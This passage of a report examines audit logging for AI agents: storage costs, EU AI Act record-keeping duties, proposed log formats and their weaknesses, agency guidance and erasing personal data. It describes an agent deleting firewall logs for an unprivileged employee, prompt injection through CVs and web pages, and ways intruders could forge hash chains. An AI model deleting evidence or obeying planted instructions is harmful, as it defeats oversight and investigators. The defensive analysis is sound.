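Most of the 80 GB is unnecessary. Suppose a 400 KB context consists of 20 messages of 20 KB each, and only the last message is new. The firm can store that message under its digest and record the whole context as a list of 20 digests. At 32 bytes each, the list takes 640 bytes:

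- new messages: 200,000 × 20 KB = 4 GB a day
- lists of digests: 200,000 × 640 bytes = 0.13 GB a day

The total is 4.13 GB, about 95% less than before, and an investigator can still rebuild exactly what the model saw at every call. Loading it all into the security platform would cost about $6,000 a year instead of $116,800. Real savings would be somewhat smaller, because agents start new sessions and sometimes replace old messages with a summary.

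The firm has to plan for this method because it affects other protections. If the log encrypts each entry under a separate key, identical messages no longer look identical, so the software must find the repetition before encrypting. A write-once lock on a message must last as long as the latest record that refers to it, since a message stored in January may still form part of a context in November. Losing one shared message would damage every context that contained it, so a second copy is worth paying for.

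The firm can save more by indexing only a summary of each call. A 1 KB summary could hold the time, agent, user, tool and outcome, with a pointer to the full text in plain storage. Loading the summaries into the security platform would cost $292 a year, and storing one copy of the full text about $416. For roughly $700 a year, staff could search every call immediately and retrieve the details as needed. OMB allows a similar division between searchable and retrievable logs.

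### Do late fixes cost a hundred times more?

At these prices, engineers' time will probably cost more than storage. Software engineers often warn that a mistake costs far more to fix the later they find it, sometimes 100 times more. If that held for missing logs, it would be a strong financial argument for building logging in early.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the claim mainly to data from large systems of the 1970s. Later sources often repeated those figures or used invented examples. Only one of the nine supposed studies in a widely shared list drew on real project data. Experts from Toshiba and IBM had reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but they gave no data that anyone could check.

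The researchers then examined 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, with more than 47,000 records of defects. Developers had logged the stage at which each mistake arose, the stage at which they removed it, and their working time. The median times in minutes were:

| Origin of the mistake | Fixed early | Fixed late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13, in the requirements review | 24, in system testing | 1.85 |
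| Design | 11, in the design review | 14, in acceptance testing | 1.27 |
| Code | 10, in the code review | 16, in acceptance testing | 1.60 |

The largest increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in the first tests of the code. This was also the only statistically significant difference. Times for the slowest tenth of fixes did not grow enormously either. For mistakes in the requirements, the cutoff for the slowest tenth rose from 42 minutes to 126.

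These results make a typical 100-fold increase in fix time very unlikely for projects like these, which were mostly small, with a median team of six people. A moderate increase is still possible, because fix times varied so much that the tests could easily have missed one, and most of the late medians were higher.

A logging retrofit changes a system that people already use. Menzies and colleagues did not measure what that costs, because their data stop before delivery. They argue that the older studies found steep increases even before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their data too. This answers the general claim, but a firm adding logs to 1,000 working agents has to find them all and change them without interrupting anybody's work. Fixing a mistake during testing involves neither task. The projects also all used the same development method, which encourages teams to find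 mistakes early, and the researchers do not extend their findings to other methods.

### Building on day one or after an incident

With no direct measurement of a logging retrofit for agents, a firm has to make its own estimate. The example below covers the same 1,000 agents. Every number is an assumption, in days of one engineer's work:

| Task | Day-one build | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agents already in use | 0 | 8 |
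| Choose the records and give each agent an identity | 3 | 5 |
| Add recording to the agent software | 5 | 10 |
| Set up separate write-once storage | 5 | 5 |
| Test and install everywhere | 2 | 12 |
| Set up alerts and run a rehearsal | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 45 |

At $1,000 a day, the early build costs $18,000 and the retrofit $45,000, or 2.5 times as much. Two thirds of the difference comes from finding the agents and installing the change everywhere, work that grows with the number of separate teams and systems. If all the agents already used one gateway, the firm could skip the search and install the change in two days. The retrofit would then take 27 days, 1.5 times as long as the early build.

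A retrofit costs nothing if the firm never needs it. Counting only engineering time, building the logs early costs $18,000 and retrofitting them costs $45,000, so building early saves money on average only if the chance of needing them later is above 40%. With a single gateway, the threshold rises to 67%. If labour were the only cost, a firm that considers an incident unlikely could reasonably decide to wait.

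After a year without logs, the firm would have no record of 73 million tool calls. If an incident then occurred and the firm could not tell which credentials and customers were affected, it would have to replace every credential and notify every customer. If that added $200,000 to the cost of an incident, building the logs early would pay for itself if the chance of an incident were above about 7%.

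## The EU AI Act: required logs, retention and personal data

The US mandate applied only to federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires private companies to keep logs if they sell or use certain AI systems. These logs often hold personal data, and EU law lets people ask a company to delete data about them. A company may therefore need a log that nobody can change without being detected but that still lets the company erase a person's details.

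### Which systems must record events

Article 12 requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

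A coding agent that repairs failing tests would not normally belong to either group, but an agent that ranks job applicants usually would. Under Article 25, a firm that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk use also takes on these duties, because it becomes the system's provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for building or marketing it. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it would probably not have required logs of the unreleased model that OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

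According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must record events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

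The Act specifies the minimum a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces against a watch list. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

The provider of a hiring agent therefore has a lot of freedom over what it logs. It could argue that the time, the application number and the score are enough to monitor the system. An investigator who suspected that an applicant had hidden instructions in a CV would also need the text the agent read, but Article 12 does not mention prompts or retrieved documents.

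### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

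The amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to keep only the logs "under their control". If the hiring agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider will usually have to keep its logs. If it runs on the employer's own machines and sends nothing back, the employer has to keep them under Article 26(6), which the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* summarises. If both hold copies, both have to keep them. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

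Logs must be kept for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Six months may be too short for an investigation. Logs kept for that long would have missed the first nine months of the SolarWinds intrusion. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the documents it lists do not include logs. An authority could therefore find out how a system recorded events five years ago but have no log entries from that time to read.

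The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same dates for the logging requirement.

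Some systems already on the market will have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarifies a grace period for them, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that those intended for public authorities have until August 2030. Older systems are the most likely to lack good logs, so some of the systems with the weakest logs will be the last that have to comply.

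### Does the Act require protection against tampering?

A provider must enable recording and then keep the logs, but Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention tampering or require a hash chain, a separate store or a check for changes.

Article 15, on cybersecurity, comes closer. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". It lists several kinds of attack, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, but not attacks on logs. An intruder could delete entries from a hiring agent's log without changing its rankings. The wording also covers only outsiders, but the person who most wants an entry removed may be an administrator at the provider.

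A regulator could read the Act more broadly. Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a log anyone can rewrite arguably does not provide it. The regulator could also argue that a company has not "kept" a log if its contents have changed. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, advises providers to protect the system against tampering, and notes that non-compliance can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. However, the word "tampering" is the institute's, and the advice concerns the system as a whole.

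The broader reading is sensible, but a company that stored its logs in an ordinary database would have a reasonable defence based on the text. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap, because it requires appropriate security for the personal data that many AI logs contain, including protection of its integrity. However, it does not prescribe a method either.

Compared with the five properties of a usable log, the AI Act's text has large gaps:

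| Property | What the articles require |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Events relevant to the three purposes; a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification |
| Integrity | Nothing specific to logs |
| Survival | At least six months, with no mention of backups or separate storage |
| Attribution | Only the people who verify a biometric match |
| Confidentiality | Data protection law still applies, and authorities must keep the logs they receive confidential |

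The 2021 US mandate was stricter on integrity, even at its basic level.

### Standards that may add detail

Technical standards could settle what a log should contain. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standards project on logging by AI systems. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. An international standard does not create the legal presumption by itself.

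*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, lists ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging, as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems. It also claims that a hash chain meets a requirement for record integrity in prEN 18229-1, but quotes no clause. A company should check the current text and status of both projects, rather than rely on descriptions in other documents, before it designs a log around them.

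### Two individual proposals for a log format

*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, hopes the IETF will adopt the draft's format as a standard, but it has not done so. This version expires in February 2027.

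Some of its requirements would suit a high-risk agent. Before the agent changes anything outside itself, for example by sending a message or moving money, the recorder must log the decision to allow the action. It then logs the result in a second entry. Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent write the entries, and that somebody other than the agent's operator run an append-only copy. The proposed retention period for high-risk systems is 12 months, twice the legal minimum.

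However, the draft is a poor guide to the law. Sharif dated this version 19 August 2026 but still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the logging duty takes effect. The draft also attributes to Article 12 a rule that logs must follow recognised standards, which is not in the adopted text. It cites Article 12 for the six-month retention period, which appears in Article 19.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file that packages an agent's session with a hash chain, an optional signature and a small program to check them. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, develops agent software. *AIVS* is also an individual proposal, and its first version was due to expire in September 2026.

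AIVS has a serious flaw, because each entry's digest leaves out the tool's inputs, its outputs and any error message. The digest covers seven fields, including the time, the tool's name and the previous digest. Suppose an entry records that an agent's browser opened an attacker's website. An intruder could change the address to the company's own homepage, and the chain and signature would still verify. The chain reveals changes only to the fields it covers, although Stone writes that it reveals a change to any field. Adding digests of the inputs and outputs would fix the problem.

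The checking program and the public key are also in the same package as the log. An attacker could rebuild the whole package, sign it with a new key and include the matching public key. Stone acknowledges that the package does not prove whose key it contains, so the recipient needs to get the key from another source.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

Non-binding government guidance addresses tampering more directly than the AI Act does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) includes the example of an agent that destroys evidence because somebody asks it to. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cybersecurity centre, published the guidance, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026 as joint advice with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

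In the example, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it permission to write almost anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The employee is not in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs directly, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete them.

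The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Either control would have prevented the deletion. Removing write access is the stronger one, since a busy reviewer might approve a request that looks like routine maintenance. It also requires a separate recorder, because an agent without write access cannot log its own actions.

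Several other recommendations address problems that appeared in the July intrusion and in the tests on coding agents:

- give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys
- record the tools an agent uses and the information it retrieves
- log changes to identities and permissions
- use several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with the system's logs

The agencies acknowledge that complete logging is difficult because long chains of reasoning and repeated context make the logs very large. They suggest storage-efficient methods but do not name any. They also specify no format for tamper-evident logs and set no retention period, so an organisation could follow the advice and keep its logs for only a week.

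### A complete log is worth stealing

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on the public internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Fortune (2025) reports that the database required no password and that the researchers found it within minutes of starting to look.

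The researchers found two unusual open ports, one of which led to a web page that accepted database commands, according to Candid.Technology. A command to list the tables revealed one called "log_stream", which contained conversations and keys in plain text. The earliest entries dated from 6 January, so the exposed logs covered less than a month. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the problem.

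Wiz also found that the page, which required no password, gave full control over the database. An outsider could therefore presumably have changed or deleted the logs as well as read them.

A hash chain would not have protected the users whose conversations were readable, and more complete logging would have made the leak worse. The main remedies are to keep some secrets out of the log, separate the sensitive text from the rest, and encrypt that text so that the company can later make it unreadable.

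### Removing secrets before writing

With redaction, the logging software removes passwords and personal details before it writes an entry. The log never contains them, so nobody can steal them from it, and there is nothing to erase if someone requests deletion.

In Stone's format, the software replaces an input field's value with "[REDACTED]" if the field's name contains one of ten terms, such as "password", "token" or "key". This would catch a field called "db_password" but miss a password inside a shell command, because that field might be called "command". It would also miss a password that a user typed into a prompt or that a tool returned, because the rule applies only to inputs. And it would remove the harmless number in a field called "max_tokens", because the name contains "token".

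Software can find many access tokens by searching the text itself for their recognisable formats. Names, health details and ordinary passwords have no recognisable format, so a filter that catches all of them will also remove much harmless text.

Redaction can destroy evidence too. If the software removes part of a web page because it looks like a credential, the investigator may lose the instruction that misled the agent. Redaction would also have hidden which tokens Hugging Face had to replace. Replacing each secret with a keyed digest partly solves this problem. The same token always produces the same digest, so an investigator with the key can check whether a particular token appears in the log. However, anyone who steals the key can test guesses against the digests, which would quickly reveal a weak password.

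### Keeping content and metadata apart

A company can store the full text separately from short records of each action, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does. Each short record holds the time, the tool and a digest of the text. Most staff who look for faults need only the short records, so far fewer people need permission to read the prompts. The two stores can also have different retention periods.

Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit log and allows only digests of them. A company that wants to keep the originals must store them in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record number. Personal data can still enter the audit log through free-text fields, which hold error messages (such as "no patient named Anna Weber") and people's reasons for overriding the agent.

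Metadata alone can be sensitive, such as a record that an employee asked a medical tool 14 questions one night. Storing the text separately also gives an intruder a second target. If someone deletes the text but leaves the short records, the log still passes verification but reveals little about what happened, so the content store also needs protection from early deletion. A write-once lock provides this, but it also prevents the company from deleting a person's data before the lock ends.

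### Erasing text by destroying its key

Encryption can let a company erase a person's text while the log stays locked. The company encrypts each person's text with a separate random key and keeps the keys elsewhere. To erase someone's text, it destroys that person's key. The encrypted copy stays in write-once storage and any backups, but nobody can read it.

Suppose an employer uses a hiring agent in March 2028. The agent opens the application of a woman named Anna Weber, whose CV mentions eight months of sick leave. The recorder generates a random value, r, and calculates a digest of the text:

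c = H(r, text)

It encrypts r and the text with Weber's key and puts the result in the content store. Record 52 of the log, e₅₂, contains the time, the agent, the tool and c. The hash chain then covers the record in the usual way:

d₅₂ = H(d₅₁, e₅₂)

In June, Weber asks the employer to erase her data, and it agrees. The stores change as follows:

| Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Content store | Encrypted text and r | The same encrypted data, now unreadable |
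| Key store | Weber's key | No key |
| Log record 52 | Time, agent, tool and c | Unchanged |
| Log record 981 | Not yet written | A key was destroyed, with the date, the reason and the people who approved it |

A checker can still calculate d₅₂ from d₅₁ and record 52, and the result will match because the chain covers c, which has not changed, and not the text itself. The log still proves that the agent opened some document at that time and that nobody has altered the record since, but it can no longer show what the document said.

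Without record 981, an intruder could destroy keys to hide evidence and describe the loss as a privacy request. The record should identify the key by a number and leave out Weber's name.

Key destruction has several weaknesses:

- The company has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups and snapshots of the key store.
- It cannot recall text that somebody has already decrypted and copied.
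- One text can concern several people. If Weber's application includes a reference from her former manager, erasing it for one of them erases it for both.
- An intruder who gains control of the key store could make the entire log unreadable by deleting a few kilobytes of keys, even though the log itself is in write-once storage.

A waiting period and a second person's approval would reduce the last risk. Extra copies of the keys would also help, but the company would have to find and destroy each one after every deletion request.

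The keys must also be independent of one another. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, destroying one event's key would achieve nothing, because anyone with the batch key could recalculate it.

### A weaker way to delete a record

In Sharif's draft, a "tombstone" replaces the whole deleted record. It notes the deletion, its date and the reason for it. It also stores the deleted record's digest so that the next record still matches.

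This keeps the log readable but weakens the chain. Suppose a tombstone has replaced record 52. The tombstone holds the digest of record 51, but the chain no longer protects the tombstone's contents. An intruder who can edit the store could change record 51 and put the new digest in the tombstone. Record 53 would still match the stored digest of the deleted record, so the intruder could rewrite any record before the deletion without breaking the chain.

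Signatures on the individual records, which the draft makes optional, would expose this if the intruder did not have the signing key. So would a digest that an outside party received before the deletion. A session's final record also contains a digest of all the links, but the draft's verification steps do not include checking it. Keeping record 52 intact and erasing only the text avoids the problem.

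### Does the digest still count as personal data?

Sharif recommends keeping a digest of the erased content so the company can later prove the content existed. The draft says nobody can reverse this digest and that the tombstone removes all personal data. It also tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form" when handling deletion requests. These positions are hard to reconcile and reflect the two sides of the legal argument.

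The GDPR covers information about a person who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. A digest is arguably still personal data because someone could guess the text behind it. If they knew everything in an entry except a date of birth, they would have about 29,000 possible dates to try over 80 years, and a computer could hash all the resulting versions and find the match in less than a second. A company might also still have another copy of the text, which would link the digest to the person immediately.

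The opposing argument is stronger when the recorder has added a long random value r, as in Weber's case. Once the employer has destroyed every copy of r, nobody can test a guess, even with a complete copy of her CV. The digest is then only a number that fits into the chain. But destroying r also removes the benefit Sharif wants, because the employer can no longer prove that a CV found later is the one the agent read. Keeping r would preserve that proof, but anyone who had r could then test guesses.

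A cautious company would treat plain digests of personal text as personal data, and use a random value that it can destroy. It would also check the rest of the record. If record 52 includes Weber's application number and the employer still has a list of applicants, the record identifies her even if the digest is not personal data. The application number belongs with the encrypted text. The company should make the same check before it publishes anything on a blockchain, because it cannot delete the entry afterwards.

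Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where that law provides otherwise. The right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. From December 2027, the employer might use this exception to refuse to delete record 52 during the first six months. It would be harder to justify keeping a full copy of the CV this way, because Article 12 requires logs of relevant events and does not mention the documents behind them. To keep the text for investigations, the employer would need another legal basis, which it should choose before the agent starts reading applications.
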